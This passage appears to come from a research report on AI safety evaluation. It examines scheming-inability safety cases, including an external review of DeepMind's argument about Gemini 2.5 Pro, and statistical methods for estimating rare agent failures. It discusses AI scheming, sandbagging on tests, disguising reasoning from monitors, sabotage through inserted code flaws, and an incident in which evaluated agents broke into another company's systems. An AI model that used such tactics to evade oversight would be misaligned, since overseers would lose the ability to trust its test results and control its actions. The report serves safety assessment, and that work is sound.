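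All of these experiments use problems whose answers a computer can check. A pilot test by He, Li and colleagues suggests that the results extend to calling software tools, but the experiments are only indirect evidence about negotiation or running a business. Games such as those in *SocialGym* could provide a reward for training social skills together, because their rules determine the winner.

### How long the finding stays valid

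A model that can do each subtask but not the whole task may become able to do the whole task without being replaced by a new model. A user can sometimes get it to succeed within minutes by giving it a reminder or asking it to write out its reasoning. The developer can also train the same model further on combined tasks, and may do so for commercial reasons unrelated to the dangerous task.

There is no standard period for which such a finding remains valid. The two-step score without written reasoning nearly doubled between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about six months apart, but it fell between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. So an evaluator can't assume either that the gap will persist or that the next model will close it. The finding is more robust if the evaluator has tried to close the gap with reminders, solved examples and brief training on combined tasks.

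A missing skill may be a longer-lasting obstacle than a failure to combine skills, because training in combining skills transferred poorly to tasks that needed unfamiliar ones. But this obstacle could also be brief if the developer trains on whole tasks that include the missing skill, since He, Li and colleagues found that such training can teach the separate skills too. After such training, an evaluator would need to retest the separate skills as well as the whole task.

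## Can testing component abilities show that an AI system is unable to scheme?

A model's failure to combine its abilities may not last, so it is a weak reason to call the model safe. A developer has a stronger reason if the model lacks an ability that the harm requires, because combining its other abilities well would not make up for the missing one. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument about scheming in 2025.

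### What scheming requires

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that the developers did not intend) through a plan of several steps. The risk from such a system is a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it does)

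A developer can try to show that any one of the three is low. Balesni and colleagues thought that nobody could yet show convincingly that a capable system would choose not to scheme, so they concentrated on showing that it can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious damage if it did, or that control measures would stop it.

A system can scheme only if it can come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. It must realise that someone with opposing goals can use oversight to affect whether it gets what it wants. It must then see that it should play along for now, weaken or evade the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and it must be able to do at least one of these.

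A system's ability to scheme can depend on where it is used. Some models may be able to work out a scheming strategy only by writing out their reasoning, which a monitor could read. These models can't scheme in a deployment that gives them no room to write it out. Others may be able to disguise their written reasoning or reason without writing anything.

Balesni and colleagues applied the inability argument to a hypothetical agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The developer trains the model on a random half of its scheming tests and scores it on the other half, so that poor prompting or deliberate underperformance is less likely to hide an ability. In the invented results, the model does well on the tests of visible reasoning and shows some ability to disguise its reasoning. Since staff would not always read that reasoning, the inability argument fails. The researchers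 expected agents able to do this kind of work by early 2026.

### Why one missing ability is enough

Suppose that every way of scheming requires some ability A. Then

P(the system can scheme) ≤ P(the system has A)

and a system that certainly lacks A can't scheme. This holds however the abilities depend on one another, for the same reason that an agent can't complete a task more often than it passes the hardest required subtask.

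Showing from component tests that a system can scheme is much harder than showing that it can't, because the evaluator's list of required abilities would have to be complete and the system would have to use them together.

An incomplete list is less of a problem for an inability argument. Even if the evaluator forgot that scheming also requires a good memory, a system that lacks A still can't scheme. But the argument fails if the evaluator has overlooked a way of causing the harm that doesn't require A. For example, Balesni and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to insert flaws into important software even if the model could never have devised the plan itself. They don't count this as scheming, but they think a full safety case should cover it.

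The developer has to establish both that scheming requires the ability and that the system lacks it. If the developer is 90 per cent confident of each, the chance that both are true could be as low as 80 per cent.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had earlier introduced the milestone method, made their inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Six external reviewers led by Stephen Barrett assessed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). As they describe it, the argument has three steps:

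1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI system needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about AI models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking out more.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks meant to require the same ability.
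3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The reviewers praised the argument for its clear claim and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are the right ones. They found the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for publishing them. They also thought DeepMind was more open than most developers about the argument's structure, its dependence on test results and the objections to it. Many of the objections in the review come from DeepMind's own list.

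They nonetheless held the argument to the standards for deploying a system that could do great damage, and set out to show that the system was not safe. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to make such a deployment decision or meant it only as research. Some of their criticisms, such as the lack of a formal hazard analysis, matter much less if it was only research.

The argument requires the model to lack only one of the abilities, so it can survive an error about the other. If the model turned out to be stealthy, it might still lack situational awareness. Suppose DeepMind has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about stealth and a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent. If they have a common cause, it could be as high as 20 per cent. Poor prompting, a weak scaffold or a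 model that deliberately underperforms could affect both sets of tests.

The reviewers would prefer DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because they think either could be enough for severe harm. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with the support of the people around it. A stealthy model that could not work out its situation might find the relevant facts in its instructions. This last example shows that testing a model without those instructions could give the wrong answer. It does not show that situational awareness is unnecessary, since a model told about its situation may then be aware of it.

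### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind bases its case for the stealth requirement on a comparison with human employees. The argument is that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers call this an intuitive analogy and found no worked examples or case studies to support it. DeepMind acknowledged that AI systems may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have skills that human overseers can't follow. It also accepted that developers might oversee AI systems less closely to save money.

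The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

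Because DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm, the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss does not meet this definition, but the CrowdStrike failure does.

Both failures were accidents, so they can't directly refute a claim about what deliberate harm requires. But people who check an update examine the update, not its author's motives, so if a disastrous mistake can pass the checks, a deliberate fault that looks the same could too. The saboteur would need only enough skill to make the fault look ordinary.

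Accidents don't show how often sabotage would work, because companies release huge numbers of updates and only the few that pass every check and then break something important become famous. If one update in a million causes a disaster by accident, a saboteur who did no better would almost certainly fail with a single attempt. But a saboteur can choose the most damaging fault and the weakest check, and an AI agent that writes much of a company's code may get thousands of attempts. The saboteur's chance of success is probably higher than the accident rate, but we can't tell from these examples how much higher.

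A deliberate act is better evidence. The reviewers briefly mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions from its controls. One employee under ordinary oversight caused a loss well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have had top human-level stealth, but the reviewers note that DeepMind never defined this term precisely. If anyone who gets past oversight counts as having it, no example could contradict the claim.

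How much stealth is required also depends on the plan. A single irreversible act has to go unnoticed only until it is done, while a plan that takes months has to stay hidden throughout. DeepMind's requirement is therefore more plausible for long campaigns than for one-off sabotage. DeepMind mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but its headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Taken literally, that claim also covers harm by mistake, and the CrowdStrike failure is a strong objection to it.

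The evidence that situational awareness is necessary is also limited. The reviewers concluded that the sources DeepMind cited show that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. One of the sources also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it.

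### What the failed tests support

The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results support the two claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks each ability. For each claim, they considered how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the strength of the evidence in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. An invented example shows how the same results can support the two claims to different degrees. Suppose the model would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time if it lacked the ability altogether, 20 per cent of the time if it could reliably do tasks like those in the tests, and 60 per cent of the time if it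 had the ability in a form that the tests mostly miss. An evaluator who started out 50 per cent confident of each claim and then saw the model fail would become 83 per cent confident that it can't do such tasks, but only 61 per cent confident that it lacks the wider ability.

The reviewers also counted only about three distinct situational-awareness tests, because nine of the eleven measured essentially the same thing. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, while two provided weak evidence against it. The scores DeepMind used for comparison came from very few people and varied widely.

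A model may also fail a situational-awareness test because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly. Either weakness might prevent scheming for now, but a developer could remove that obstacle by improving the model's persistence or tool use, without changing its situational awareness.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a harder problem. A model that understands its situation may have a reason to fail a test of that understanding. Evaluators can sometimes argue that a model is incapable of sandbagging, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument can't be used when the test is for abilities that sandbagging requires. They suggest monitoring the model's reasoning during tests, or training it on examples of good performance and then testing it on similar tasks. Neither method is certain to work. The reviewers list the lack of a "proof" against sandbagging among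 the case's faults. No existing method could provide such a proof, but DeepMind could have provided evidence against sandbagging.

Ability is also a matter of degree. The reviewers thought DeepMind's pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary and might be too low. A model that scores below the mark may still succeed over many attempts in deployment, and any limit on that risk would depend on the transport assumption.

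The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. In other industries, the most dangerous systems often must have a failure probability of no more than about one in a billion. An evaluator would need about three billion independent tests without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. By that standard, no test-based argument about a frontier model could succeed. The reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

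### Which system lacks the ability?

An AI model in use is part of a larger system. The reviewers describe a system with eleven components, including the model, the scaffold, the software that assembles its prompts, its memory, the software that gives it access to tools, the monitors, and the people who assign and check its work. They think DeepMind tested mainly the model.

Suppose a model tested in a single session never identifies who reads its output or which company it is working for. In deployment, the software that builds its prompts might include the team's internal documents, and the memory might keep notes from earlier sessions. The model's abilities would be the same, but the system would have information that the model could not find in the test. The scaffold may also let the model combine many actions that each look harmless. To show that the system is unable to scheme, a test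 would have to show that a necessary ability is missing from the whole system, and a test of the model alone can't do that.

At one point the reviewers describe the model as "the only thing" DeepMind's tests cover. This is an overstatement, because they also describe situational-awareness tests in which the model acted as an agent on a computer, which requires a scaffold. The more important problem is that the agent in the tests may have had different tools, information and memory from the agent DeepMind's staff would use.

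It is also unclear where the system would operate. DeepMind limited its argument to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind itself or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. Permissions and monitoring differ between teams, so a system that could do little damage in one team might do a great deal in another. If the developer relies on permissions and monitoring to show that the system is safe, its argument no longer rests only on the system's inability to scheme.

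The conclusion can also go out of date quickly. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But situational awareness, planning and the ability to work out what other people believe all make an agent more useful, so developers are working to improve the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. The reviewers recommend specifying in advance what observations would invalidate a safety case.

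### Reusing the argument in 2026

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four colleagues examined whether another company could reuse DeepMind's argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they invented a firm called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

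RobotCorp's draft safety case aims to keep the chance of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. Of this, it allows 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The part about the robots' software relies on three protections:

- The agent lacks the ability to scheme, as DeepMind argued.
- Automatic checks and human reviewers catch harmful code before it reaches the product.
- Physical limits on the robots prevent injury even if harmful code gets through.

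Barrett and colleagues expect future versions of this safety case to drop the inability argument. Many of the objections to DeepMind's case remain unresolved, and RobotCorp sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes any death or a loss above $10 million. A lower threshold makes it less plausible that causing harm requires stealth at the level of top humans. Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm in the earlier review, but it was 46 times RobotCorp's limit.

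Without the inability argument, the other two protections have to be much stronger. Suppose harm occurs only if all the protections fail, and they fail independently and at the same rate. The total risk would then be about 1 in 40,000 with three protections that each fail one time in 34, or with two that each fail one time in 200. RobotCorp has not yet gathered evidence that its code checks fail this rarely, so its draft supports funding more work on the controls but not deploying the agent.

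Barrett and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's case was really a control case, because it assumed that DeepMind would oversee the model. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. The researchers would welcome a true inability case, which customers could build on, but they think such arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

As a sign of this, they cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported that about 700 agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, so the incident is not clear evidence of scheming. It also provides little evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it shows why tests of one agent at a time may miss what a group of agents can do.

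DeepMind has since made stealth and situational awareness part of its regular risk process. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In that version, DeepMind treated its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and did not use them to decide whether a risk was acceptable. In version 3.1, it added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that such levels concern "significant but not severe" harm and that reaching one triggers a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. Adding the level does not imply that DeepMind's current models lack these abilities.

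## How can an assessment check its inference from parts to whole?

Evaluators cannot let an AI system attempt severe sabotage to check a prediction based on component tests. But many other tasks are safe to run from start to finish, and evaluators can use those to test the inference from parts to whole. It makes sense to start with tasks that the agent completes often enough for evaluators to count its successes.

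### Compare the prediction with full runs

Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent passes them in 80, 70, 60 and 90 per cent of tests from prepared states. If it passes each milestone at the same rate in real use, once it has passed the earlier ones, it should complete about 30 per cent of full runs. The evaluator then runs the full task 100 times to check. If only 12 runs succeed, the agent is losing something between milestones, such as a password it found and then forgot. If 45 succeed, the milestones probably miss other routes to the goal, or the prepared states made the tests harder than the real task.

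Both figures have sampling error. With 100 tests at each milestone, the prediction is accurate to within about 7 percentage points, and 100 full runs are accurate to within about 9. Any result from about 19 to 41 successes is therefore consistent with the prediction. With only 25 tests at each milestone and 25 full runs, that range would be about 7 to 53 per cent, so neither 12 nor 45 per cent would count against the prediction.

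A prediction can also match the result by luck, because successes by other routes can offset failures between subtasks. Evaluators can check for this by grading each full run twice, as Højmark and colleagues did, once on whether it reached the goal and once on whether it passed every milestone in order. If the prediction was 30 successes and 30 runs reach the goal, but only 15 of them pass every milestone in order, the prediction matched only because the other 15 got there another way.

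Published comparisons have found predictions that were too high and others that were too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on segments of work with software services, both separately and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the predicted and observed success rates were both about 84 per cent, but large errors in individual test environments cancelled out. For chains of 20, the product of the separate rates was 41 per cent, but agents completed 74 per cent of the chains. Part of this difference comes from grading, because a chain can pass without earning every mark that the separate tests require.

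Second tries can also make full-task success higher than the product of the step success rates. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 16-step tasks. When started from correct intermediate states, it chose the right action 82 per cent of the time over the last 12 steps. Multiplying that rate across the 12 steps gives a 9 per cent chance of getting them all right, yet the model completed 16 of 20 full tasks, probably because the software rejected wrong actions and let it try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product as only a baseline for this reason. In its model of long runs, survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers.

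*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports cases where models completed fewer long tasks than their results on short tasks predicted. One Qwen model completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks, which predicts 33 per cent for tasks four times as long if errors are independent, but it completed 22 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but correlation would raise the completion rate if the success rate on each step stayed the same, so the steps in the longer tasks were probably harder for this model. The ten models tested did better than predicted on average, completing 50.5 per cent of the longer tasks, against about 34 per cent predicted from their average on short ones.

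Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works best when the steps are separate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success followed this product rule in 28 of 36 combinations of model and controlled task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system designed to keep steps separate, where each model call handles one step and receives only the information needed for it. An agent that breaks into a network over many hours does not separate its steps this way.

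A good match between predicted and measured success on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Suppose an unlisted route adds one success in every 1,000 runs. If the listed route succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the true rate is 30.1 per cent, a difference too small to notice. If the listed route succeeds once in a million runs, the true rate is still about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate based on the listed route is too low by a factor of about 1,000. Evaluators can repeat the comparison on harder and harder tasks to see whether the error grows. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a check that stopped at chains of two would have missed the error.

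### Count how many runs reached each stage

The full runs can also show where a prediction failed. This table continues the example in which 12 of 100 runs succeed.

| Milestone | Pass rate from prepared states | Full runs that reached it | Full runs that passed it | Pass rate in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Second | 70% | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Third | 60% | 56 | 14 | 25% |
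| Fourth | 90% | 14 | 12 | 86% |

The table shows that the problem is at the third milestone. It also shows that the full runs provide little evidence about the fourth, since 12 passes in 14 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 57 to 98 per cent. In AISI's first test of the Cooling Tower range, the number of attempts at the industrial stage would have been zero.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* used counts like these to trace Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent weakness at reusing information to the earlier stage of finding it. In the paper's main task, an agent has to find a generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value. The model completed 5 of 15 runs, but it had found the value in only 6, including those 5. In a larger experiment, it completed 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value.

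The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had the opposite problem. It usually found the value, but completed only 90 of the 249 runs in which it did. An evaluator who relied on the old diagnosis would have tried to fix the wrong stage.

Stage counts can also show that a test never measured what its designers intended. Another task in the same paper was meant to compare how agents behave when they retry an action and get a second unclear result. None of the 20 runs got that far, so the comparison had no data. The paper counts a stage as reached only if the agent's own record contains evidence beyond the attempt itself, such as a reply from a server.

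### Start later stages from the agent's own states

A pass rate of 60 per cent from prepared states and 25 per cent in full runs suggests that the starting points differ. The evaluator can test this by saving the states in which the agent itself reached the third milestone and restarting the agent from them. If it passes 25 per cent of the time with its remaining budget but 60 per cent with a fresh one, the earlier stages are using up too much of the budget. If a fresh budget makes no difference, the likelier cause is something in the state, such as a missing file or a cluttered record.

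*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that coding agents can do worse when they start from a state closer to the goal. In the experiment, agents inherited unfinished work that another agent had wrongly submitted as complete. On one benchmark, the typical inherited program already passed 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests, yet the success rates of five agents were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The agents didn't know that the earlier attempt had failed, so these figures don't transfer directly to milestone tests.

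Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from many points in their own failed runs to measure how the chance of success changed. They rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded commands and checking that the results matched. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. In the other 24, the results didn't match because programs printed values that changed each time. The method also takes many restarts, an average of 331 for each failed run of one agent.

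Reading the record of a failed run takes less work than restarting it, but is much less reliable. Four leading models tried to identify the first mistake in the same failed runs. The researchers tested steps the models had named by restarting the run 16 times from before each step and 16 times from after it. Two-thirds of the tested steps showed no fall in the chance of success. This test can miss a small fall, but it would usually have detected a large one.

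### Multilevel splitting

Engineers estimate the chance of rare events by saving and restarting simulations in a systematic way, known as multilevel splitting. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a simple version for communication networks. Applied to an agent, it would work like this:

1. Choose a measure of progress and a series of rising levels that ends at the goal.
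2. Run the agent many times from the normal starting point. When a run reaches the first level, save everything needed to resume it, including the state of the computers, the agent's memory and its remaining budget.
3. Pick saved states at random and run the agent onwards from each, until it reaches the next level or the run ends.
4. Repeat this for every level, then multiply the shares of runs that reached each one.

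The number of restarts affects precision and the resources needed. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues, which suggests keeping the number of runs stable from level to level. For example, if one run in ten reaches a level, each of those runs gets ten copies. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes an adaptive version that chooses the levels along the way by concentrating effort on the runs that have made the most progress.

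Splitting resembles the milestone method with the agent's own states, but it must count every success as having passed every level, including successes by another route. In the earlier intrusion example, 40 of 100 runs logged in to a second server and half of those reached the database, but the milestone method missed ten other runs that would have opened the database directly. With splitting, the evaluator lets all the runs finish and counts 50 as past the first level. Of the runs restarted from those 50 states, 60 per cent succeed on average, because a fifth start at the goal and half of the rest reach it. Multiplying 50 per cent by 60 per cent gives the true rate of 30 per cent.

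The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, if the levels and numbers of runs are fixed in advance, the saved states are complete, and the agent makes its random choices afresh after each restart. But an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most repetitions. For example, if the direct route works once in 10,000 runs, 100 runs from the start will almost certainly miss it.

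Højmark and colleagues compare milestones to subset simulation, a related method that creates new cases by altering old ones. An evaluator might draw 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 with the most harmful responses, and make small random changes to those until there are 1,000 again. The method accepts changes by a rule that preserves the original relative probabilities of prompts above the harmfulness cutoff for that round. Each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 20 per cent of the prompts meet the definition of the rare event after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

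*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that thresholds must be easy enough that each round isn't itself a rare-event problem, but hard enough that the method doesn't need a huge number of rounds. Setting the thresholds from the samples can also introduce a small bias. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the method to prompts and responses. The method is less convenient for long agent runs, because changing an early command usually means rerunning everything after it.

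### Weighted ensembles

Højmark and colleagues recommended looking at weighted-ensemble methods, which researchers first developed to simulate proteins. These methods keep some of the runs that seem to be making no progress. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 1/100. After an hour, two have a foothold in the network and 98 do not. The evaluator replaces all 100 with 50 runs copied from the first group and 50 from the second. The first 50 share a total weight of 2/100, or 0.0004 each, and the other 50 share 98/100, or 0.0196 each.

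The estimate is the total weight of the runs that succeed. If five of the runs with a foothold reach the database, the estimate is 0.2 per cent. If one run from the other group also reaches it by an unexpected route, the estimate rises to 2.2 per cent. The method therefore includes alternative routes, but one unexpected success can change the result elevenfold.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, proved that the estimate is unbiased for text generation however the evaluator groups the runs, but the grouping still determines whether the estimate is useful. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When the researchers grouped unfinished stories at random, 91 per cent of the estimates were zero. Grouping them only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling.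 The best method grouped them at first by the model's internal activity and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even with this method, separate estimates typically varied by more than the quantity they were measuring.

These experiments involved text, not agents that use tools. For an agent, the evaluator would also have to copy whole computer networks and would need a measure of progress that doesn't just repeat the milestone list. Work by Shen and colleagues suggests that restarting agents is feasible, but they used tasks that the agent completed in two to six of eight attempts, not tasks with success rates as low as one in a million.

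### Vary the help, the attempts and the budget

An evaluator who suspects that one obstacle is holding an agent back can test this directly by giving the agent a hint about that obstacle. *Beyond End-to-End Success* compared a hint about which network services used which protocol with a message of the same length that contained no useful information. With the hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95.4 per cent of runs, up from 65.5 per cent, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate fell from 98.9 to 79.1 per cent. Help can therefore make an agent worse, as the lists of sub-goals did for some phone apps, so evaluators can't treat success with help as an upper limit on success without it.

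Repeated attempts at the same tasks show whether failures come from chance or from a common cause. Further attempts will complete more of the tasks if the failures come from chance, but will add little if they have a common cause. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an average pass rate doesn't show how success varies between tasks, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

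How to summarize repeated attempts depends on the risk. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and distinguished the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. A business that wants a dependable assistant needs to know the chance that all attempts succeed, but one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

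Some of the repeated attempts should let the agent keep its notes, files and footholds from earlier failures. If its pass rate rises from one attempt to the next, the transport assumption is false and a limit based on fresh starts is unsafe. If every attempt fails, consistency between repeated tests shows very little. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show that a test comparing an agent's possible next actions can look perfectly stable because all the actions tie at zero. They recommend reporting the share of these ties and the overall success rate alongside any measure of agreement.

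Evaluators can use larger budgets and better scaffolds to check whether a failure reflects a limit of the agent or of the test. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tried, failures at smaller budgets are weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. After any substantial change to the model, scaffold or budget, the evaluator has to compare predictions with full runs again, because a prediction that was accurate for the old combination may not be accurate for the new one.

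### What others need to know

Readers can judge an inference from parts to whole only if the published assessment includes the following:

- **The system and the task.** This means the model version, scaffold, tools and budget, the normal starting point, and what counts as reaching the goal.
- **The milestones.** The evaluator should say when it fixed the list, why it thinks each milestone is compulsory, and which other routes it looked for.
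- **The starting states.** A human expert's solution, another agent's work and the agent's own earlier run are different conditions.
- **Counts for every stage.** "Five of the six runs that reached this stage" is more informative than "83 per cent".
- **Missing runs.** In the hint experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, technical faults ended seven of 276 runs, none of them in the group with the hint. Five were in the group that got the uninformative message, and the researchers showed that the result held whether those five would have found the value or not.
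- **Predicted and observed success.** The comparison should have ranges for both figures and include the tasks on which the prediction did badly.
- **Assumptions about repeated use.** The evaluator should say whether a limit counts attempts at one milestone or complete runs, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do, and what it assumes about lost progress and learning.

Some of this information, such as the route through a network or the details of a laboratory procedure, may be too dangerous to publish in full. The stage counts are rarely too dangerous to publish, and a developer can release them with each milestone numbered instead of named. Outsiders can still use them to recalculate the estimate under different assumptions.
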